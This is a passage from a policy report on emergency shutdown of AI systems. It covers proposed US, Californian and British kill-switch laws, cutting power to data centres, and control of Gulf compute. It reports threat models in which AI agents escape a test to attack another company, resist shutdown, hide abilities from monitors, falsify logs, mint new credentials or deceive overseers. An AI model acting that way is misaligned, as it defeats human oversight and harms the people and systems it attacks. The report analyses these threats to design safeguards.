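The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model, give it less compute, disable one of its capabilities or move the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The bill does not itself require these gentler controls, although they would often be the most useful ones. For example, a hospital that relies on a model could probably cope better with slower answers or an older version than with losing the model entirely.

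The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They would also include some warning signs, even if they harmed no one, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its abilities from a monitor.

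The definition excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but they had escaped from it and were attacking another company. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it was probably not written with that case in mind.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the government act earlier. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could halt or limit a developer's work when its conduct posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This could prevent a disaster, but an official would have to judge a danger that had not yet appeared.

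Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check the company's compliance, for instance by inspecting the site. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the decision, but the bill sets no deadline.

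The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the process could take up to a week. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

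A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the required controls, could cost up to $2 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of the maximum fine for disobedience would equal a year's AI revenue. A company earning $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, would lose only a fifth of its daily revenue. If obeying meant switching off its main product, paying the fine would be cheaper. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which might be the more serious threat.

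Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This could help, because the intelligence director might know that an apparent malfunction was really the work of foreign hackers. But neither official would hold a key, because the Secretary's order would be valid even if both objected. British ministers made the same distinction between consultation and joint decision over American cruise missiles in 1983.

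Changing "in consultation with" to "with the agreement of" would give each of the other two officials a veto. This would help guard against a rash or misinformed Homeland Security Secretary, but it would do little to restrain a president, who can dismiss all three. The Ronin theft suggested counting independent parties instead of signatures, and by that test the three officials would still amount to one key holder.

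The bill does create a different kind of split, between the government and the company. Either could stop a model, so it would run only while both allowed it. The government would consent by doing nothing, as the overseers of Control Room do. It would need to know what was happening, yet the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. If a company took all 15 days, officials would be unable to act on most emergencies until they were over.

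### A button for the company, and a study in California

The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill, would require a shutdown switch but let the company decide when to use it. Its sponsor, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have one. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September he asked the Senate to approve the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.

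Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the attempt to pass the bill through a faster procedure, but the bill is still pending. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad rule, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. All three American bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

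Kennedy's bill addresses the risk that a company might want to stop a model but be unable to. That risk is real, since OpenAI built Control Room only after the July attack. But the bill adds no key holder, so it does nothing about a company that could stop a model but chooses not to.

California has so far ordered only a study. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to assess whether a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models, regularly tested by an independent body, would be feasible and effective (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026). The agencies also had to consider placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories and making companies report more kinds of loss-of-control incident. On 23 September, Newsom's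 office announced the outside experts who would help (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

Newsom's new order revives an idea he had rejected. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. The order does not require any company to install a switch. The state legislature would have to pass a law first, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom has raised the possibility of a special session to do so.

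The independent check would be a useful addition to any of these schemes, since a company has little reason to disclose that its switch doesn't work. But the checker would be in much the same position as the assessors now entering OpenAI, with the right to examine the switch but not to use it.

### A British power over data centres

The British proposal is the only one of these that covers data centres as well as models. In a Commons debate on 2 June, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre". He had proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential computer systems. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported him, as did Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation.

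The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the government make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life.

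The regulations would also have to make operators install the equipment they needed to obey an order and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have secure channels for sending instructions. Before restarting after a shutdown, the operator would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent a repeat. Of the American proposals, only California's plan for regular outside checks comes close to these drills. A drill tests the switch, but also whether the message arrives, whether the night staff believe it, and whether the backup generators start up and keep the machines running after someone cuts the mains power.

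If an operator disobeyed, or seemed about to, the government could close the premises or turn the systems off itself. This goes further than the Kill Switch Act, under which a company that ignored an order would face fines and a lawsuit. The minister would have to give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and award compensation. The minister would also have to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

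The proposed text gives operators less protection than Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes. The article says that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. The text requires notice "as soon as reasonably practicable" of action already taken, and its right to go to court covers the government's enforcement measures, not the original order. An operator that obeyed at once would presumably have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which has no special provision for compensation.

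Sobel wanted the power to cover the development of superintelligent AI as well as cyberattacks, and to apply when there was enough evidence that something would go wrong. His text would probably not achieve this, because it applies only after an important system has been compromised, and only to AI that is available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A dangerous model that a company was secretly training in a British data centre would meet neither condition. The model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had never put on the market, might also have fallen outside the power if it had been running in London.

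The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there, arguing that ministers had no clear legal authority to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes the government as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and reports its view that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said that companies were responsible for making their products safe and that the bill already improved data centre security.

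The government's point about other countries is correct, but the amendment's claim is narrower. Although a British minister could not stop a model running in Texas, they could stop one in Slough that was attacking British hospitals, and that would help even if similar models existed abroad. The government's argument is stronger against using the power to prevent superintelligence, because a developer could move the work overseas. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but said that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies was the other half of the problem.

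On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Better information would help anyone deciding later on a shutdown, but the amendment as described does not give anyone the power to order one.

### Who should decide

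Supporters of a government power to shut down AI systems think that companies will be slow to stop a product that makes money. Companies don't always resist pausing work. OpenAI paused much of its own research after the July attack, though this affected experiments, not paying customers. The June order is a better illustration of the supporters' concern, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the same weakness was, and both models would have stayed on if the decision had been Anthropic's alone. Anthropic argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new releases of advanced models.

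That may have been the right outcome. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, calls the order a sledgehammer because it hit allies and adversaries alike and named no particular target. The Department of War (the Pentagon) had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation, still unconfirmed, that the government was singling the company out. Officials explained so little that outsiders could not tell whether the order came from a security concern, a mistake or a grudge.

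A government can also fail to act when it should. In September, President Trump said the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", WLRN reports. The Kill Switch Act would give his Homeland Security Secretary the power to order a shutdown. An administration that acts within days on a hacking risk might ignore signs that a system had escaped its developers' control, particularly if acting would help China catch up. This is a reason to let the company and the government each stop a system without the other's agreement.

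TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden order could interrupt work at businesses that depend on a model unless they have another ready to take over. Chavez proposes limits that would reduce the damage. Except in real emergencies, the government would state which law it was using, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. It would choose the narrowest restriction that worked, and essential public services would keep running even during a full cutoff. He designed these rules for America's allies, but American customers could benefit from the same protection.

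Attackers might also use the switch themselves. Members of Parliament raised a version of this danger on the day they debated Sobel's amendment. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a copy of the official record, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee described the alarm in Norway and Denmark at finding kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Sobel said in the same debate that London is Europe's largest data centre market. If all of London's data centres had equipment that responded automatically to a ministerial signal, an attacker who took control of the signalling channel could shut them down together.

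His amendment does not require the equipment to work that way. The operator could receive the order on a screen and call the ministry on a known number before acting, much as ICANN's staff check a file with Verisign. This would take a few minutes and defeat most forgeries. It would not help against a genuine order from a minister who had been deceived by false evidence.

### What a second consent would add

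If a shutdown order needed a second person's approval, another minister could give it most quickly, because two ministers can speak within minutes. The second minister might notice that the first had misread a report or was acting in anger. But both serve the same president or prime minister, so requiring them to agree protects the public only from a minister acting alone.

A regulator would have technical knowledge and could monitor the systems continuously instead of learning about them during a crisis. Its independence depends on who can dismiss its head. Chavez cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as a sign of how much control American presidents have over the officials meant to apply such safeguards. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that in Britain, Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, a government body that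 tests advanced models. The institute would have the expertise, but it would need protection from ministers before its approval counted as a separate key.

Judges are the hardest for a government to pressure. A judge could not be expected to know whether an AI system was escaping, but could ask whether the law covered the order and whether a narrower order would be enough. The June letter was weak on both points. A judge might still have approved it, since courts often defer to governments on national security. In an urgent hearing, the judge would also probably hear only the government's side, so a mistake in the official briefing could mislead both the judge and the government.

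The error rates invented earlier for key holders can also roughly illustrate the effect of involving a judge. Suppose again that each party independently orders a stop in 1% of safe cases and misses 10% of dangerous ones. The company can always stop its own system.

| Who can stop the system | False stops ordered by the government | Missed stops if the company judges honestly | Missed stops if the company refuses to act |
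|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | None | 10% | 100% |
| The company, or one official | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| The company, or an official and a judge together | 0.01% | 1.9% | 19% |

Adding the judge nearly eliminates false stops by the government but nearly doubles missed stops, in which a dangerous system keeps running. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on the company. Missed stops remain rare if the company can usually stop its own system, but if it fights every order, the system keeps running in almost one dangerous case in five because the judge has doubts.

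The delay depends on how many judges are available. If each person has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, as assumed earlier, there is a 64% chance that the official and one particular judge will both answer in that time. If any one of three judges on duty can approve the order, the chance rises to 79%, almost as high as for the official alone. The judge would also have to read the evidence, which might take an hour or two even in a simple case, and an AI system attacking other computers could do a lot of damage in that time.

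The government could avoid the delay by stopping the system first and getting the judge's consent afterwards. British surveillance law has a similar rule for urgent cases. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept communications normally needs approval from a senior judge, serving or retired, before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister can act at once, and the judge has until the end of the third working day to approve the warrant or let it lapse.

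Applied to AI, this would let one official stop a system immediately but not keep it off. Suppose the judge had to decide within 24 hours. The middle row of the table would apply for the first day, with few missed stops, and the bottom row would apply after that, with very few false stops. The company would have time to give its side. If the order was a mistake, the company would lose a day of business instead of the 19 that Anthropic lost. The judge's decision would also come much sooner than the official's reconsideration under the Kill Switch Act. A government could still abuse the power by issuing a new order each time the old one ended, so the law would have to require new evidence for a second order.

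It would also have to settle what happens if the judge never answers. If the order lapses, an AI system could get itself switched back on by jamming the court's communications for a day. If the order continues, a government could keep a company closed by keeping the case from reaching a judge. A reasonable compromise would be to leave the system off while officials tried other judges on a list drawn up by the courts, not the government, and to end the order after a week if none had approved it.

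## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

If an operator ignores a shutdown order, officials could try to cut off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, that US officials could not lawfully do this fast enough to stop an escaped AI system, and that backup power might keep it running even if they did. They add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

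### Six steps, with the power last

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or cancel its login credentials | The developer or cloud company | It has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
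| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the site | The data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from networks | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the company that rents out the data centre space | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
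| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute abroad |

The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer might be unwilling to act, the developer might be unable to act, the AI system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control.

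All four would normally happen together only through very bad luck. But a capable AI system could cause them deliberately, by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it. The AI would then be a shared cause of failure, like the one in the earlier error-rate example.

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system, because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

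Under the licence, the developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines, so it can't shut the agent down. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't work either, because the agent keeps creating new ones under the company's verified billing account. The agent also gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The landlord could still switch off the rented machines. But it would be cutting off a paying customer whose records looked normal, so it might reasonably want a court order first.

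### From the power line to the chips

A large data centre typically gets its electricity from a high-voltage line through a substation, which lowers the voltage. The utility can open the circuit breakers on the line from its control room. The data centre usually owns the switches beyond the substation. Its main switchgear, a bank of large switches, can supply the building from the grid or from diesel generators.

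Batteries sit between the switchgear and the chips. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains how they work. When the grid voltage drops, the batteries take over instantly, and in a longer outage they last until the generators start. Some sites have a few large battery units of 2 to 5 MW each, and others have a 3 to 4 kW unit in every server rack. A third design uses a heavy spinning wheel, whose momentum keeps the power flowing while a diesel engine starts.

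The data centre's staff control all this equipment, so the utility can open only the first switch in the chain.

Even that switch matters little at some sites, such as a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI powers with its own gas plant. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon called the site critical to national security. Cutting its power would require stopping the plant or its gas supply, and part of the government would probably object. Other data centres connect directly to a power plant that also serves the grid. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that federal regulators have ordered new forms of grid service for such sites that are willing to limit what they draw from the grid.

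### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Data centres in Virginia have shown three times since mid-2024 how well backup power works. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of sites at 60.

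Many of these data centres had controls that count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the controls move the site to backup power and leave it there until someone switches it back by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment. NERC found that it didn't return for hours.

About 1,500 MW left the grid again in a similar event on 17 February 2025. In the next event, at 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose from another 230,000-volt line. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power and that the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. They had left in two waves about a minute apart, because the first departures raised the grid's voltage and caused more sites to disconnect. PJM, which runs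 the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., lost nearly 4% of its demand in the largest transfer it had experienced.

NERC found that the data centres' own controls, not the utility, disconnected them in July 2024. In July 2026 they again disconnected themselves. The events show that thousands of megawatts of load can move to backup power within seconds, and that much of it can stay there for hours. They don't show how long the sites could keep running if a utility deliberately kept them disconnected.

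### Emergency powers for a different emergency

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to stop an escaped AI system. Officials have emergency powers over electricity, but those powers are meant to prevent blackouts, and officials can even use them to make a data centre run its generators.

From 13 to 16 October 2026, for example, a federal order let PJM direct power plants to run and, as a last resort before the most serious level of grid emergency, call on customers' backup generators (T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*). An order first issued on 30 June had done much the same for data centres and other major facilities, but exempted critical services such as first responders, air traffic control and water treatment (BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*, 2026).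 That was the third time in 2026 that PJM had requested and received this authority, according to *The Record We Won’t Know for Sixty Days* by the pseudonymous grid commentator kilovar1959 (2026). A data centre that obeys such an order disconnects from the grid but keeps computing on its backup generators.

PJM also wanted to let large customers connect without new generating capacity to match their demand if they agreed to have their power cut back as a grid emergency approached. On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected the plan, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail electricity rates. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, one commissioner, David Rosner, said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state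 regulators had to write the rules.

FERC approved a registry of sites that need 50 MW or more, which could help officials find a very large data centre quickly. But Colgan and colleagues warn that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a dangerous system could be on a smaller site. Even 10,000 H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, need only about 14 MW.

Texas has gone further than most states. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, gives the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its utilities three ways to reduce demand from large customers:

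- When ERCOT has run out of nearly all its other market options, it can have utilities require certain new sites, generally of 75 MW or more, to switch to backup generators or use less power.
- Utilities must have equipment in place to cut the demand of most large customers connected after 2025 during "firm load shed", meaning deliberate blackouts to save the rest of the grid.
- ERCOT must set up a service that pays large customers to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

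The equipment for firm load shed is the closest thing in the act to an outside power switch. But the act requires it for electricity shortages, and gives officials no basis for using it against a dangerous AI system when there is enough power. Using it would also leave the backup generators running. The act also requires new large sites to disclose those generators to the utility, which must pass the information to ERCOT, and this is more useful for planning a shutdown.

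A utility can also get a customer's consent to supply restrictions in advance. Hydro-Québec, for example, supplies cryptocurrency miners on terms that let it restrict their demand for up to 300 hours a year. A state could require a large AI site to agree to an emergency shutdown procedure as a condition of connection, and the utility could then enforce that procedure under its contract.

If there is no such contract and the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, where a judge could order the data centre's operator to shut it down. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day, sometimes before hearing the other side, but the government would still need a legal claim and evidence. In the Brown scenario, the break-ins might give the government a claim, but evidence would be harder to gather because the agent has falsified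 the logs.

In a partial precedent from 2011, a federal court let the US government take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send the malicious software on those computers a command to stop. Nobody defended Coreflood in court, whereas a data centre company would have lawyers and would need to protect its other customers.

### From the order to silent chips

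Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more optimistic about stopping an AI system in a single building. He told the Arizona Daily Star (*AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*) that this "could be trivially easy", for example by pulling a plug or blocking internet access. He and the Brown researchers disagree less than it seems, because the difficulty depends heavily on whether the operator helps.

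The example below is a 100 MW data centre with enough diesel for 48 hours. The times are rough assumptions, counted from when officials have found the site and decided to stop it.

| Stage | Operator helps | Operator refuses, utility cuts the line | Operator refuses, officers enter the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the request, or get a court order | 10 minutes | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Warn other customers and prepare | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours |
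| Stop the generators and open the switches inside | 10 minutes | Not possible | 4 hours |
| Wait for the fuel to run out | None | 48 hours | None |
| Total time until the chips stop | 40 minutes | 74 hours | 30 hours |

Opening the utility's breaker takes a fraction of a second, so it hardly affects the total. If the operator refuses, most of the time is spent getting the court order and stopping the diesel generators. Sending officers and electricians into the building is much faster than waiting for the tanks to empty, but they need to know which switches to open. Without the operator's wiring diagrams, four hours could be optimistic.

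The operator could also order more fuel, so a government that cut the power line would have to stop deliveries too. At full load the generators would burn about 27,000 litres an hour, nearly a tanker lorry's load. A site with its own gas plant wouldn't need tankers, because its fuel arrives by pipeline.

An operator might want to help but be locked out of its own software by the AI. Its staff could then open the switches by hand, so the shutdown would take little longer than in the first column. The power switch may be most useful here, since it doesn't depend on any of the software the AI has compromised.

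Daily chip licences of the kind Petrie proposes would stop the same chips about a day after a refusal, without a court order or anyone entering the building. But the licences would need a kind of chip that doesn't exist yet, while the electricity can be cut with existing switches.

### A power switch with two keys

A power interlock is a lock that stops people from opening or closing electrical switches in the wrong order or without the right key. Electricians working on the same machine already use a simple form of split control. Once the switch is off, each electrician puts a personal padlock on it, and nobody can turn it on again until every padlock is removed, so any one of them can keep the power off.

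A data centre could use the same rule for restarting after an emergency, with one padlock for the operator and another for an outside authority. Stopping the site needs a different rule, because if a stop required both the operator and the government, the operator could block it by refusing. Colgan and colleagues worry most about that case. The operator should be able to stop the site on its own, and two outsiders acting together should be able to stop it without the operator. One outsider could be an official with a judge's approval, as the previous section suggested, and the other could be the utility, whose engineers would check that the cut was safe for the grid.

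The interlock has to control every source of power. The simplest place for it is between the batteries and the chips, where the grid, generator and battery supplies have already joined. With large battery units, a 100 MW site would need locks at about 20 to 50 points. If each rack has its own battery, the site could have 25,000 to 33,000 batteries, far too many to lock individually. The interlock would then have to block the generators before disconnecting the grid, because the loss of grid power would otherwise start them. The rack batteries would then run down, which normally takes minutes.

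People would probably have to turn the keys at the site. A switch that works over a network is faster, but hackers could hijack it, and an AI system that controlled the building's software might switch the power back on. Mechanical locks prevent both, but they can't be used until the key holders arrive.

#### Keeping people safe

In July 2026 one data centre fed power back into a broken line three times, according to Dominion, the local utility. A line worker who assumed the line was dead could have been killed. The interlock must therefore lock open the connection between the generators and the outside line, and electricians must test the equipment before touching it. Large switches can produce a dangerous electrical flash when they open under load, so staff should operate them from a distance where possible. Lighting, fire alarms and door controls need a separate supply that stays on.

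#### Protecting other customers

In rented space like that in the Brown scenario, the dangerous system might occupy a few rows in a building that also serves a bank or a hospital. Separate switches for each customer's machines would let staff cut power to one customer without affecting the others, but somebody has to install and label them before the emergency.

The rest of the grid has to be protected too. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reports ERCOT's estimate that losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once would put the Texas system at risk of failure. Disconnecting one 100 MW site would not endanger the grid, but disconnecting a 3,000 MW campus all at once would. Disconnecting the campus in ten blocks of 300 MW, a minute apart, would take only nine minutes longer and give power plants time to reduce their output.

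#### Drills and restarting

Data centres regularly test whether their generators keep the computers running when the grid fails. A shutdown drill would test whether the key holders can cut all power to a hall and keep it off. The operator could move work out of that hall beforehand. Some drills should take place at night and without the managers' help, since the operator might not cooperate in a real shutdown. An outside electrician should also look for any generator or cable that isn't on the plans.

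Restarting needs as much care, because servers often resume their previous jobs when the power returns. Investigators should first disconnect the site from the internet and copy its stored data, including the logs and the model's weights. A power cut erases anything held only in the chips' working memory, so some evidence of what the AI was doing may already be lost. The two parties could then bring back a few racks at a time. NERC also wants large sites to reconnect gradually, because a sudden return of demand can strain the grid.

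### The case for preparing anyway

Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". It is useless if the AI can quickly move elsewhere, and does little against a site with its own gas supply. But it fails for different reasons from software controls. An AI system may defeat several of the earlier steps at once by stealing credentials and falsifying its logs, but it can't close a mechanical switch that way.

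Preparation would also be fairly cheap. Most of the work is finding the switches, agreeing who may use them and writing the legal powers in advance. In the example above, removing the 24-hour wait for a court order would cut the shutdown time from 30 hours to 6 if officers entered the site, with no new equipment.

FERC has ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for large data centres by 31 December 2026, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through brief voltage dips. These standards concern grid stability, but the draft already calls for technical data on how each site disconnects and recovers. Anyone planning an emergency shutdown would need much of the same information.

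A shutdown rule attached only to the grid connection would give companies another reason to build their own power plants. A state could avoid this by attaching the rule to the data centre's building permit instead, so that it covered every source of power on the site.

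## Data centres answerable to two governments

Cutting power to a data centre is already hard when one government has authority over both the company and the building. In the Gulf, chips that need US export approval sit in data centres on another state's territory, and the two governments can interfere with them in different ways. These sites are the closest working example of AI compute controlled by two states.

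The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is huge and unfinished. Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, is much smaller and already in use.

### Who owns, runs and powers the sites

The campus plan covers 26 square kilometres and up to 5 GW of data centres, but only the first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, has moved beyond planning, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The Emirati AI company G42 is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42 (Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*).

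The first 200 MW should start operating this year. By August the construction company, Khazna, had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and was installing equipment, according to one of its executives in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described the first 200 MW as almost finished, though The National said it was unclear how far the work had got.

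The part of Shaheen III that uses AI chips is the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East and ranked 22nd in the world in June. The fullest account of how it operates is *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm with a financial interest in the subject. The firm is KAUST's security consultant, its staff helped design G42's security system while at another company, and the paper recommends a permanent role for such consultants. The paper is useful as a description of the arrangements, but its conclusion that they work well needs independent support.

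| | UAE-US AI Campus, first phase | Shaheen III |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Emirati companies: G42 leads the project and Khazna constructs the buildings | The university |
| Running the chips | OpenAI and Oracle, under the plan announced in 2025 | The university |
| Electricity | State-backed Emirati companies | Alvarez & Marsal do not name the supplier |
| Export permission | US Commerce Department | US Commerce Department, with conditions negotiated for this machine |
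| Outside checks | Audits agreed between the two governments, and a US export control officer in the country | A security consultant approved by the Commerce Department |

The Emirati entries in the table amount to one key holder. Two state-backed companies, Taqa and EWEC, are building a 1 GW gas plant to supply data centres, and The National reports that state bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. If the government wanted the site switched off, the landlord and the power company would be unlikely to object. Control is effectively divided between the Emirati side and the American companies that are due to run the chips.

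### Restricted access and hired inspectors

US export licences for these sites set conditions on how the owner runs them. G42 works inside a computing system it developed with the US and Emirati governments, which officials call a regulated technology environment. The system has strict rules on who can use it and for what. KAUST adapted a committee that had reviewed research computing projects since 2009, adding checks on AI models, data and the intended use of the results.

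In Alvarez & Marsal's general model, staff check a user's identity and affiliations before opening an account, and approve one project at a time instead of giving general access. They apply the same rules to users logging in from abroad as to users on site. They also keep an inventory of chips by serial number, control whether trained models can leave, and watch for unusual activity, which they must report. An independent consultant checks all this continuously, and the government receives the reports.

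These checks are good at showing that the chips are still there, but less good at showing what they are doing. Reading customers' inputs and outputs would reveal more, but it conflicts with customer confidentiality and local data laws. Measuring the workload from outside avoids that conflict, though Alvarez & Marsal concede that engineers have only partly worked out how to do it. The firm also warns that an approved customer could use the machine for somebody else.

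Keeping the consultant independent is also difficult. If the operator pays the consultant, as companies pay their auditors, a consultant who reports too much may lose the next contract. Alvarez & Marsal list conflicts of interest among the unresolved questions.

The consultant does not hold a key either. Like the RAF officer whom Heseltine wanted to report on cruise missile movements, the consultant can raise the alarm but must leave the decision to a government. The US export control officer in the UAE has a broader and less precisely defined job. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes it as monitoring trade in sensitive goods alongside the Emirati authorities, which does not amount to a right to enter a server hall.

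### Who could stop the chips alone

Any one of several parties could stop either site without anyone else's agreement. Neither government has reported a shutdown drill, so the times below are rough estimates. They exclude the time a party takes to decide to act.

| Who acts | How | Time until the chips stop | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff running the chips | End the jobs and shut down the servers | Minutes | Very little |
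| The owner of the building | Open the switches inside | Under an hour | The operator's staff, for a while |
| The host government | Order the owner to act, or send in police and electricians | About an hour, or several if the owner resists | Very little |
| The US government, if an American company runs the chips | Order the company to stop | The same day | Local staff or police who keep the servers running |
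| The US government, if a local body runs the chips | Revoke export permission | No fixed time, perhaps years | The chips need no further permission to work |

The American estimate of a day comes from the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which the company obeyed on the day it arrived. How much of the campus such an order would affect depends on who has the chips. Under terms reported in 2025, the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there (Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*). If that split holds, the US government could quickly stop about four fifths of the chips by ordering American companies to shut them down.

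Washington can't stop the machine at KAUST this way, because the university runs it itself. KAUST might well comply with a request, since it will want more American chips one day. But Washington's quickest means of stopping a site depends less on the licence conditions than on the nationality of the company that runs it.

### Permission to buy

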